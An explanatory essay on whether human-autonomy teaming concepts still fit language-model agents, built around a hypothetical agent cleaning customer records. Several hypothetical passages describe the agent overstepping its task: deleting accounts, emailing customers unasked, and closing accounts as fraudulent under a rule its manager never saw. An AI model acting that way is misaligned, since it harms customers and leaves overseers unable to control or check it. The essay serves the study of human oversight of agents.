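# Human-autonomy teaming frameworks and language-model agents: which assumptions fail and which concepts survive

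## What human-autonomy teaming is, and how a language-model agent differs from earlier machines

Human-autonomy teaming is the branch of human factors research that studies how people and autonomous machines work together toward a shared goal. Human factors deals with the fit between people and their equipment, such as cockpits, control rooms, cars and hospital devices. Most teaming research dates from the 2010s, and most of its experiments used military or emergency simulations in which the machine had a known task and role. By contrast, the language-model agents now arriving in offices take instructions in ordinary sentences and choose their own next step. Researchers disagree about how much of the older work still applies to them.

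### From automation to teaming

Automation came first, and the field still quotes Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 definition of it as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out. Lifts and autopilots are examples. The designer fixes the function in advance, and the machine tends to fail unexpectedly at the limits of that design, a weakness researchers call brittleness.

The glossary of the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of the research by the main US scientific academies, applies the word "autonomy" to systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed or foresaw, and that direct themselves to some degree. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how autonomy differs from automation with two machines a pilot might depend on. The pilot uses the autopilot without worry, setting a heading much as one picks a floor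 in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's safety depends on a machine in both cases, but the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, whereas relying on the drone means giving up control and believing that it will help when needed.

Teaming means working alongside a machine of the second sort. A 1991 NASA report already described a crew member and an "intelligent system" as a team that actively cooperates, but for a long time there were few machines on which to test the idea. The term "human-autonomy teaming" became common only in the second half of the 2010s.

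The field's working definition comes from *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a 2020 literature review by Schelble, Barron and colleagues. The review has the same main title as the Lyons paper, and later papers cite it as O'Neill and colleagues, after another of its four authors. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* defines such teaming as people and autonomous agents working interdependently toward a common goal, with each agent taking on its own role or set of tasks. "Interdependently" means that what one member does affects what the others can do. Having its own role means that a person would have to fill that role if the machine weren't there. The agent also needs some power to act on its own initiative. A spreadsheet may be useful, but it doesn't meet this definition because it proposes nothing and has no role of its own.

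The reviewers found 76 experimental studies that met the definition. All were simulations, 57 of them of military or emergency work. The reviewers left out research with physical robots because a body can change how people react to a machine. McNeese, who co-wrote the review, reports in the slides *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* that mixed teams have generally performed worse than all-human ones, mainly because designers had not given the machines teaming behaviours.

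### Four concepts

Function allocation means deciding which parts of the work the person does and which the machine does. With a dishwasher, for example, the person scrapes and loads the dishes and picks a programme, and the machine washes and dries. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better and what machines do better, and designers have argued over such lists ever since. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of human-AI teaming, reports that robotics researchers now also study how the division should change as the task and surroundings change.

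Levels of automation are a ranked scale of how much of a task, and how much authority over it, the machine holds. Take a spam filter. At a low level it flags a suspicious message and leaves the decision to the owner of the inbox; higher up, it proposes to delete the message and waits for a yes; higher still, it deletes the message and the owner can fish it out afterwards. The best-known scale, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* shows how researchers use such a scale. Participants oversaw four software agents that detected objects on a mission, and did so under four settings:

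- manual: the agents gave no help with identifying an object;
- advice: they suggested whether it was friendly, neutral or enemy;
- consent: they marked the type, and the participant confirmed or changed it;
- veto: they marked the type and went ahead, and the participant could review and change the decision.

The 2020 review counted a machine as a teammate only if it reached level 5 or higher on the ten-level scale. At level 5, the machine proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves.

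Mica Endsley defined situation awareness in 1988 as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A driver on a motorway sees brake lights several cars ahead, understands that traffic is bunching up and expects the nearest car to slow. Team situation awareness extends this to a group. Each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require, and the members understand the situation similarly enough to coordinate. A passenger reading the map can miss the brake lights but needs to know which lane the driver is in as the exit approaches.

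Shared mental models are teammates' compatible understandings of the task, the roles and each other's likely behaviour. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs have one if both assume, without having to say so, that the person at the bottom sets the pace and that a stop on the landing means a turn. Lyons and colleagues say these models also cover the equipment and each member's strengths and weaknesses, and cite research in which human teams performed better when they shared such models.

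### How a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. An agent is such a model run in a loop, with access to tools. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out how the loop works in Codex, the company's coding agent, and the same pattern is common to agents of other makes:

1. A person types an instruction. The software around the model places it in a prompt, together with a description of the available tools.
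2. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. The software usually draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete.
3. The output is either a message to the person or a tool call, which is a request for some action such as listing the files in a folder, querying a database or sending an email.
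4. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out and appends the result to the prompt.
5. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next output. The loop ends when an output contains a message and no tool call.

A run is one attempt at one task, from instruction to finish. It may take three steps or several hundred, and nobody writes the sequence beforehand because each step depends on the results of earlier ones. The last message may be a question or a report that the work is complete.

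People can stay involved while the agent works. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the arrangements developers have tried and groups human contributions by type. Sometimes people supply information that the agent cannot get or safely guess, such as a login or a business rule, and sometimes they correct the agent. When the stakes are high, they keep the power to redirect or stop it.

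### Two jobs

The first job comes from the laboratory that supplied more of the 76 studies than any other. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a crew of three that flies a simulated reconnaissance aircraft and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer works the camera. They talk by text chat. A mission has 11 or 12 targets and lasts at most 40 minutes. For each target, the crew should exchange messages in a set order. First the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint, a named point on the route. Then the pilot and the photographer negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. Last, the photographer reports whether the picture is good. The pilot was a person in some crews and a program in others.

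The second job is a hypothetical but ordinary office request. A sales manager gives a language-model agent access to the firm's customer database and an email account, and types, "clean up the customer records". The agent might list the tables, count the entries, and find the same customer under two spellings, telephone numbers in four formats, and several hundred accounts with no order in years. It could merge entries, reformat them, delete them, or write to customers to ask for a current address. The manager was thinking only of the duplicates but did not say so.

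In both jobs, a person and a machine work on something the person wants finished, and the machine acts on its own between messages. The jobs differ in five ways.

*Maintaining Team Training Efficacy with Autonomous Synthetic Teammates* (Myers, 2016) describes a software pilot with six goals: set the airspeed, set the altitude, set the course, set the waypoint, send messages and receive them. The pilot picks each waypoint from a list of 109. The experimenters planned the surprises, such as a new target in mid-mission, and the pilot responded to them with the same controls. An agent asked to "clean up" customer records has no comparable list. The scope of its task depends on what it finds, which tools it can use and how it interprets "clean up".

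**The division of labour.** On the aircraft, each person's seat determines their role before take-off. The pilot and photographer have to negotiate because neither can do the other's job. The manager's sentence assigns no roles, so any division of labour has to emerge during the run, and may not emerge at all. The agent could choose which of two duplicate entries to keep, or it could list the duplicates and let the manager choose. It might reasonably do the first for misspelt names and the second for accounts with unpaid bills.

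A language-model agent also differs from earlier machines in **regularity of behaviour**, though the difference is easy to overstate. The software pilot was built in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thought, so that it would forget, remember and take time over things much as a person does. Its wording varied with the situation, and on four missions it stopped interacting with its human crewmates altogether. Still, it had a single repertoire that a crew could learn. In 2021, Lyons and colleagues could describe machines in general as "deterministic, algorithmic entities". By contrast, a language-model agent given the same instruction and the same database twice can take different steps and produce different results, partly because its output at each step is usually drawn from a probability distribution. For example, it might merge the duplicates and stop on Monday, then also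 delete the dormant accounts when given an identical copy of the database on Tuesday.

**The form of the instruction.** The program had a vocabulary of about 58,000 words but still struggled with the variety of English that people type, so Cooke and colleagues gave the human crew members templates for writing to it. A navigator was to put everything about a waypoint into one message of short, full sentences, such as "The next waypoint is TKE. It is a target." The researchers warned participants to avoid abbreviations and spelling mistakes, because the program was unlikely to recognise "haere" as the waypoint H-area. The program, acting as pilot, replied with stock messages that had one or two blanks to fill. A language-model agent accepts nearly any phrasing, including misspellings, but the instructions it receives often contain much less information. For example, the manager need not say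 what a clean record is, whereas the navigator's template required the airspeed limits.

**The stability of the machine.** According to Myers, the software pilot took more than a decade and millions of dollars to develop. Each crew flew its five missions with the same program in one seven-hour session, so whatever people learned about it in the first mission still held in the fifth. The company that supplies the sales manager's model can replace it between one month's clean-up and the next, sometimes under the same product name. The manager learned when to check the agent's work by using the old model, and those habits may not suit the new one.

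### More than one theory

Teaming research in the 2010s never formed a single theory that could be tested against these five differences. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) mapped the literature by who cites whom and found five clusters with different concerns and no consistent definition or terminology. They also criticised the 2020 review for relying on levels of automation, a scale they consider too blunt for complex interactions between people and machines. Some researchers had already objected to the scale in the 2010s, preferring to start from how teammates depend on one another.

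Researchers disagreed even about the basic terms. The review placed the line between automation and autonomy at level 5, while Lyons and colleagues hold that it "lies in the eye of the human beholder". They also think that close cooperation with a machine wingman draws on social habits that humans evolved for foraging and fighting in groups. McNeese is less keen on the comparison with people, and holds that an AI teammate need not be humanlike and should not interact the way human teammates do.

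Much of the field explains good teamwork by the knowledge that members have in common, called shared mental models. Cooke and colleagues at the aircraft laboratory instead favour interactive team cognition, the theory that a team's thinking consists in its interaction: who tells what to whom, and when. Crew members can together have all the knowledge they need and still fail because they pass it on badly or late. The laboratory therefore computes a coordination score from the timing and order of the messages about each target.

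Because of these disagreements, anyone criticizing the older research has to say which framework they mean. An agent that behaves differently from run to run seems to fit poorly with a theory that depends on teammates anticipating one another, but it may fit better with one that focuses on the messages they exchange. An instruction that doesn't say who does what is a problem for function allocation as Fitts practised it, with the lists drawn up first, but it may not be a problem for methods that let the division of work change along the way.

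## The view that open-ended agents break the premises of teaming theory

Some researchers think the problem lies in the assumptions of teaming theory, as well as in the poor fit between old experiments and new software. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*. They would keep team situation awareness, which they treat as a theory of how teams coordinate, but they argue that it assumes teammates become easier to work with over time, which may not be true of a language-model agent.

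They blame open-ended agency, by which they mean an agent's ability to choose and revise its actions, outputs and even objectives in ways that nobody can fully specify beforehand or fully verify afterwards.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Trajectory uncertainty is uncertainty about what the agent will do within a run. The agent cleaning up the sales manager's customer records may start with duplicates, find that half the addresses look out of date, and decide to email the customers. It is hard for the manager to tell when the agent has changed course and whether there is still time to step in.

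Epistemic uncertainty concerns whether an output is well grounded. Suppose the agent reports that 40 accounts belong to firms that have closed. It may have found bounced emails, guessed from a lack of orders, or made the number up, and the sentence would read equally well in each case. Some outputs also have no correct answer to check against. Whether a record is "clean", for example, depends on what the sales team wants to do with it.

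Regime uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the same agent will follow the same policy next time. The policy may change, for example, because the supplier provides a new model, because the IT department connects the agent to the billing system between the March and April clean-ups, or because the agent's stored notes from March lead it to treat every dormant account as unwanted.

Earlier machines had all of this in milder form. A planning program chose from a list of actions that its designers had written, and its rules stayed the same until a person changed them. Human colleagues are open-ended too, but Lou and colleagues argue that norms and accountability constrain them. A new human assistant would probably ask before writing to 600 customers, knowing they would be blamed for a mistake.

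Regime uncertainty is the weakest of the three, because the commentary groups a supplier's updates with the agent's own adaptation. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a call for longer studies of how people interact with AI, lists fixed system prompts, training rewards and training data among the influences on a language model's replies. An agent may therefore produce different results on Monday and Tuesday under one unchanged policy. A person can in principle learn the spread of results that a fixed policy produces, but that knowledge may be of very little use once the policy is replaced.

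### The assumption under attack

Team situation awareness explains coordination through shared mental models. Teammates form expectations about the task and each other, act, compare what happened with what they expected, and adjust. After enough rounds, they can anticipate one another without saying much.

The theory has a good deal of evidence behind it. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance, and further studies that link a team's awareness to its performance. But this link doesn't show that practice brings teammates' understandings closer together. Lou and colleagues identify the assumption that repeated interaction improves alignment because teammates discover and correct discrepancies. This works only if what they are trying to understand stays stable enough. It did in the simulated aircraft, since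 each crew flew all five missions with the same software pilot.

According to teaming theory, the gap between the manager's and the agent's understandings of the job should shrink. Some of the mechanisms in the commentary would only stop it from closing, while others would widen it. To illustrate, suppose the gap starts at 100 and the corrections after each run remove half of what remains. If nothing else changes, the gap falls to 50, then 25, and soon hardly matters. If changes in the agent or the work add 20 back after every run, the gap levels off at 40. If each run enlarges existing misunderstandings so much that the gap grows by a tenth even after corrections, it grows without limit.

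### How repeated interaction could drive teammates apart

A run's early steps limit its later ones. Suppose the agent decides at step 3 that two records with the same email address belong to the same customer. It merges them, recalculates the order histories, picks out the biggest accounts and drafts a discount offer for each. Two branches of a firm that share an email address now count as one large account, and every later step builds on that error. The manager who reads the offer at step 60 sees a sensible letter. The agent also revises its version of the task faster than a person can follow. Lou and colleagues conclude that quick agreement can be a bad sign, since the pair may have settled on a view of the task that neither had examined.

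Experiments on conversation lend this some support. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports on more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of generation task. Performance was on average 39% lower in conversations of several turns than in answers to a single message. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models tended to make assumptions early, produce a full solution too soon and then rely on it.

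Those models are now old, and the users were simulated, but work from 2026 finds related problems. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) covers 17 models on three clinical benchmarks and reports that the chance of a model adopting a wrong suggestion built up over the turns. This is nearly the opposite of early commitment, because the model abandons a position it should keep. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier research on models that answer too soon and on models that abandon a correct early assessment for a later suggestion. Extra turns therefore seem to hurt performance, though early commitment is only one of the reasons.

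Corrections can also go out of date. In April the manager finds that the agent has been deleting accounts with no orders for a year, and tells it to ignore anything less than three years old. This works until June, when the supplier brings in a more cautious model that flags accounts for review and deletes nothing. The three-year rule now hides accounts the manager would have liked to see. Lou and colleagues call this corrective obsolescence, and expect such mismatches to accumulate unnoticed and then become apparent all at once.

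Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe something close to this in their own work at Microsoft Research. They kept written goals and specifications in a repository, which their agents consulted first. The team's thinking changed in meetings and in sessions with agents, but the written goals often weren't updated, so they could be stale or contradictory. The repository also held 186 meeting transcripts, and people struggled to tell which material an agent was using. However, an agent with a perfectly stable policy would have run into the same problem, because it was the team's thinking that had changed while the instructions stayed the same.

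Another mechanism, feedback endogeneity, arises because people correct what the agent shows them. Suppose the agent reports 412 merged duplicates and 37 doubtful cases. The manager checks the 37, changes five and approves the rest. The feedback misses any mistakes among the 412, and if the agent stores the approval in its memory, later runs may apply the same merging rule more freely. The agent's output then partly determines the feedback meant to correct it, and each round can reinforce a shared understanding that is wrong.

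People may also forgive the agent's errors too readily. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of sustained language-model use, draws on research into forgiveness between people and machines. Users who treat a system as a social actor capable of "missteps" can forgive its errors and so keep a view of it that the evidence should have led them to question.

People lose control of an agent most easily when its results look good. The manager opens the customer list, finds it tidy, and would agree with any summary the agent gave of its condition. But the agent has started closing accounts it classifies as fraudulent, under a rule the manager has never seen. Lou and colleagues call this oversight decoupling, in which a person can see outcomes but not the policy behind them, and mistakes agreement about outcomes for control. Two teammates can also understand a task identically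 and still disagree about what one of them is entitled to do next.

The commentary proposes returning authority to the person at set points, such as before the agent goes beyond the original task or commits resources irreversibly. This requires the person to pay attention at those points. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become habitual, although most of the requests were probably safe.

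### What still holds, and how to measure it

Lou and colleagues still keep the three levels of situation awareness, but they change what people need to be aware of at each. Perception used to mean noticing an output. With an agent, it means noticing when the run changes direction, such as when the agent switches from editing records to emailing customers. Comprehension means understanding how the agent has divided the job and whether those parts together would still accomplish what the manager wanted. Projection means anticipating the agent's next step, how it will trade one aim against another, and whether it will keep making that trade in the same way.

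They want to apply the same levels to the agent. Its awareness would consist of the cues it takes in, its working model of the task and the person's intentions, and its projections of what comes next. *Navigating Team Cognition* mentions a dispute over whether situation awareness applies to autonomous systems at all. Some researchers argue that machines exist to relieve people of taskwork so that people can maintain the awareness. The commentary's main proposal depends on the wider usage because it compares the person and the agent.

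That proposal is projection congruence, the degree to which the person and the agent anticipate similar futures and give similar weight to competing objectives over time. The manager and the agent might agree exactly on which 300 accounts are dormant, so that their perception and comprehension match. Their projections would still differ if the manager expected the accounts to be flagged and wanted to win the customers back, while the agent planned to delete them to tidy the database.

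Lou and colleagues say that any comparison should be between distributions of possible futures rather than single predictions, but they give no formula. Suppose the manager puts the chance that the agent will flag a dormant account at 80%, archive it at 15% and delete it at 5%. The firm then runs the agent 100 times on identical copies of the database, and it flags the account in 40 runs, archives it in 20 and deletes it in 40. A simple measure could add up the smaller percentage for each outcome, which gives an overlap of 40 + 15 + 5, or 60%.

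The score in this exercise counts all disagreement alike, although most of it concerns deletion, the only outcome the manager may be unable to reverse. It also measures what the agent does over many runs, which may differ from what the agent is projecting at a given point in one run. Asking the agent for its plan is easier, but the plan is another fluent output that may not be well grounded. Lou and colleagues suggest building systems that produce structured records of the inputs they used, the intent they inferred and the futures they considered. They also suggest using interpretability methods to translate a model's internal states into concepts people recognise. They concede that human expectations tend to be symbolic or narrative, while a model's are high-dimensional numbers, and that agents revise their projections at varying rates, so a single measurement is not enough.

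The humans may also disagree with each other, leaving no single human view to compare with the agent's. If the sales team wants to keep old accounts and the legal team wants old personal data deleted, an agent that agrees with one team will disagree with the other.

*Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (Metzger, 2026) proposes an easier method for software teams. They would score an agent's specification, prompts and constraints before it does any work, then test whether the score predicts good collaboration. A rapid literature review found only a few papers with metrics specific to software engineering, and those lacked operational definitions. If the commentary is right about regime uncertainty, a score taken before deployment would also have to be redone whenever the policy changed.

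### How well the argument holds up

*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* is a conceptual commentary and presents no new data. Some of its support comes from research on a simpler situation, in which a person decides whether to take a piece of advice. It claims that an agent's early output anchors people's thinking through the rest of a run, and relies partly on a 2022 delegation study by Fügener and colleagues to support this. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, cites the same study as an example of work on discrete classification tasks and says that researchers have paid far less attention to long, multi-step processes. Anchoring may well be stronger over 60 steps than over one, but it may also be weaker, because a long run gives people more chances to notice a problem.

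The same four scholars were more hopeful in an April 2025 review, which treated AI's capabilities as underused in teams and proposed research on how to form, coordinate, maintain and train human-AI teams. It presented shared mental models and trust-building as part of how teams reach high performance. A year later, the scholars were asking whether those processes might backfire. The question is fair, but it came from rethinking the theory, not from a trial in which such a team failed.

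Others also see a break but locate it in different places. Simões-Marques calls agentic AI a paradigm shift because people now hand over an intention and some constraints instead of a series of steps. An agent may make hundreds of decisions before showing anyone a result, and users overestimate their control of the process, a problem close to oversight decoupling. Yet the proposed remedy is ecological interface design, a method from 1992 that makes the constraints on the work visible to the operator. *New Frontiers in Human-Agent Team Modeling and Evaluation* (2025), a panel at the main US human factors conference, started from the position that traditional ways of evaluating these teams no longer capture their complexity. In *AI as Collaborative Partner*, Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues criticize the research settings, where people give orders, the division of tasks is superficial and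 everyone speaks in complete, unambiguous sentences. This criticism is easier to defend, since a theory can be sound even if researchers have tested it only in settings that are too simple.

Feigh (2025), writing from within human factors, takes a milder view. *Human-Autonomy Teaming with Generative AI* agrees that the new work deserves its own label, but lists much that carries over, including the need for transparency, the role of the human and most of the performance measures. The differences Feigh identifies are that agents can reason about a teammate's strengths and preferences, take on a wider range of tasks and show more emergent behaviour. None of these implies that practice makes teammates diverge. Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues (2026) used the literature on human teams to organise their guidelines for working with language-model agents, which they drew from 93 empirical papers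 and a workshop with 15 experts. Ten other experts thought the guidelines could help teams avoid pitfalls. Expert approval is weak evidence, but it suggests that the older stages of teamwork still describe some of how people work with these agents.

The concept of team situation awareness was also less static than its critics imply. In 2022 the National Academies expected responsibilities to shift between people and AI during the work. They concluded that teammates would have to keep updating their understanding of goals, plans and assignments, whereas earlier teams could have relied on a fairly stable mental model. They did not anticipate that the updating itself might do harm.

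The evidence on repeated use is limited and mixed. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent work for longer and approved fewer individual steps, but they also interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This resembles learning and fits the older theory reasonably well, but it doesn't establish that users interrupted at the right moments or understood the agent any better.

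The field cases from Lindley and colleagues offer the closest look at shared understanding over time. Seven members of a machine-learning research team described how people who thought they were pursuing the same objective came to hold subtly different versions of it. Nobody disagreed openly, and the differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by increasing the volume of code and analysis beyond what any one person understood. The meetings restored the team's shared understanding. In a separate scientific team, an agent asked the group structured questions before starting work, and one question drew three different answers from three people, who could then sort out the difference. Lindley and colleagues treat this as an old problem in cooperative work that agents have intensified, and they build on earlier ideas such as coactive design, which starts from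 how teammates depend on one another. Their cases are small, and they chose them to develop a framework, not to test one. Still, people's understanding diverged in these teams whether or not an agent's policy had changed, and they restored it when they set aside time to do so.

A direct test would follow person-agent pairs through many runs of similar work. Half would keep the same model and tools throughout, and the other half would get a new model partway. If understanding improved steadily with a stable agent and declined only after the switch, the old premise would hold, and the task would be to manage the changes. If understanding declined even with a stable agent, Lou and colleagues would be right about the premise itself.

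## The view that the older frameworks already allowed for such agents

The view that older frameworks already allowed for language-model agents draws on research that predates those agents. Some researchers expected machines to become harder to anticipate as they became more capable, and listed what designers would have to provide to compensate. Others studied the people who supervise machines, and their findings concern human attention and skill, which did not change when machines began running on language models.

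### The Basic Compact

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, start from Herbert Clark's work in linguistics on joint activity, in which what each party does depends on what the other does over a sustained series of actions. Clark compares playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The notes may be the same, but the duet players also have to coordinate. In the same year Klein's group, joined by Robert Hoffman, reduced the theory to four requirements:

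- The participants enter a Basic Compact, an agreement (often unspoken) to work together, give some ground on their own short-term goals and repair misunderstandings when they find them.
- They are predictable enough for each to plan around the others.
- Each can redirect the others as conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

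Klein's group added ten challenges for anyone building an automated teammate, and several apply to the sales manager's agent. An agent should signal when it can't keep its side of the compact, much as a driver rushing to an emergency turns on flashing lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. If the agent loses access to the billing data halfway through the clean-up and carries on by guessing, it has broken the compact. It should also make its intentions and coming actions obvious, renegotiate goals when the situation changes, and draw people's attention to what matters without flooding them with messages. The group was thinking of airliners, where flight computers sometimes left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

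Klein's group also saw that these aims conflict. Making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and people may be reluctant to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. The group made this point 22 years before Lou and colleagues wrote about regime uncertainty. It also noted that bureaucracies with high staff turnover rely on explicit procedures because their people have little shared experience. A firm whose supplier replaces the model every few months is in a similar position.

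Klein's group thought that no machine existing or in prospect at the time could enter fully into the compact. At best, they thought, a future agent might take part like a small child or a novice, taking instructions too literally and missing nuance. Language-model agents handle nuance much better. But an agent can write "I'll check with you before deleting anything" when nothing in the software enforces the promise, so fluency alone doesn't satisfy the first requirement.

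### Coactive design

These requirements gave designers goals but no method for meeting them. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offered a method, developed for robots, in *Coactive Design*. They define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that the parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint work. A dependency is hard if the work can't go ahead without the other party's help, as when a robot has to move a crate too heavy for it. It is soft if the help only makes the work faster or more reliable, as when one party mentions that it has started to rain.

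Supporting these relationships requires observability, predictability and directability. Observability means that each party can see what matters about the other's status and its knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings. Predictability means that each can reasonably rely on the other's actions when planning its own. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, whether with an order or only a warning. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, asked only for observability and directability, and treated seeing what the machine will do next as part of observability. Johnson and colleagues want only as much of each quality as the designer's chosen relationships need, since too much information can also cause problems.

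Johnson's team used the method in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. At first, the team recorded a successful grasp of the hose as a script and had the robot replay it. This kept failing because the robot couldn't verify its grip and the replay gave the operator no chance to check. The team then showed the operator each upcoming action and let them change, repeat or skip it. The operator used 50 scripts over the five hose runs, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

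The team won with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. The win doesn't prove that the method works, because the teams also differed in skill and software. The hose scripts are better evidence for the continuity view than the score. The robot remained unreliable, and the team did well because a person could see what the robot was about to do and change it.

### The customer-records job, row by row

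Johnson and colleagues derive such requirements from an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into steps and lists the abilities that each one needs. For every possible performer, the designer marks whether that party can do the step reliably, less than reliably, only in part or not at all. The designer then marks whether a teammate's help is impossible, necessary, or useful for reliability or speed. The sales manager's request might produce a table like this:

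| Step | Who can do it | Who can support whom | Must be observable | Must be predictable | Must be directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible duplicates | Agent, less than reliably; manager, very slowly | Manager makes the agent more reliable by spotting false matches | Each suggested pair and the reason for the match | Agent reports its matching rule before any record changes | Manager can alter the rule or reject a pair |
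| Choose which entry to keep | Either, less than reliably | Agent speeds up the manager by laying out the entries; manager corrects the agent | Both entries, with last orders and unpaid bills | Agent asks whenever a bill is unpaid | Manager can pick the other entry |
| Merge the entries | Agent | Nobody, once the merge is running | A log of every change | The merge touches only approved pairs | Manager can restore a saved copy |
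| Decide what happens to dormant accounts | Manager; agent only in part | Agent lists the accounts; manager must supply the firm's policy | Dates of last orders and any legal reason to keep the data | Agent always stops here | Manager chooses to keep, archive or delete |
| Write to customers | Agent, with permission | Agent drafts; manager must approve | The text and the full list of recipients | No email leaves before approval | Manager can edit, remove names or cancel |

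The case in the first row resembles that of an earlier robot that Johnson and colleagues use as an example. The robot could steer around obstacles but couldn't always determine whether it could drive through one, so it sent its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The agent can match email addresses, but it may lack the information that two branches of a firm share one. The manager probably knows this, so they need to see the matched pair (observability) and be able to reject it (directability). The agent must also stop and show its matches every time (predictability).

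Merging is more like keeping the robot upright. The contest's network had a delay of at least half a second, so the operator could do little to help the robot balance, and the team concentrated on making the walking reliable. A person can't usefully help with 412 merges that take a few seconds either, so the designer has to make the merging reliable and save a copy of the database first.

The last two rows contain hard dependencies, for different reasons. The agent can't decide what to do with dormant accounts because it doesn't know what the firm wants. It is able to email 600 customers but has no authority to do so. The method covers both cases because Johnson and colleagues include permissions and prohibitions among the reasons for a relationship.

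The table does not require the agent to work the same way each time. The agent may search by email address on Monday and by telephone number on Tuesday, and the manager will still see the pairs before any record changes. However, the analysis starts from a list of steps, so if the agent decides to look customers up on the web, nobody has analysed that step.

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, expect the need for this kind of support to grow with the machine's intelligence. They point out that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors, and that the US Department of Defense's investments in autonomy increased its operating costs. Their examples come mainly from vehicles and aircraft, so the evidence that the same holds for language-model agents is suggestive but not conclusive.

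### What supervision does to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about factories and power stations that run chemical or physical processes. Designers automate what they can, and the operator is left to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

Monitoring an automatic system does little to maintain the skills needed to run it by hand. Physical skills fade with disuse, and people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when an alarm sounds. By then something unusual has usually gone wrong, and the job demands more skill than normal. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time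 to do this.

People aren't good at monitoring either. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Asking operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Human factors researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

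The lumberjack effect makes part of this argument testable. The effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps in routine work but hurts more when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues base their case on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more within one stage of the work or continued into later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This ranking is related to the ten-level scale, whose value researchers dispute.

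They then ranked the results within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rank orders that runs from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51, from 16 experiments), but also with worse performance when people had to take over after a breakdown (−0.34, from nine) and lower situation awareness (−0.29, from 11). The trade-off was steeper in six experiments where the automation crossed from analysing information to choosing what to do, with correlations of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although only two of the six seem to have measured the latter. A language-model agent is well past that point, since a system must choose actions to be an agent.

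In 14 of the 18 experiments the participants were students, which leaves open whether experts do better. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the lumberjack effect. Situation awareness rose with automation, and the crews did not handle failures any worse. Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in a valve, while the automated system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings mattered but not their current values, and noted that the crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. They concede that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The sales manager's situation is the kind Wickens and colleagues have in mind, because the agent itself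 makes the mistake.

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley adds reliability to the argument. She describes an automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, she lists the causes as lapses of vigilance, changes in the feedback people receive, and the difference between processing information actively and passively. On this account, better agents would not make the manager a better overseer. A manager who will check every batch when one merge in ten is wrong will probably stop checking when the rate falls to one in 10,000. The firm may still be better off with so few bad merges, but it can't count on the manager to catch them.

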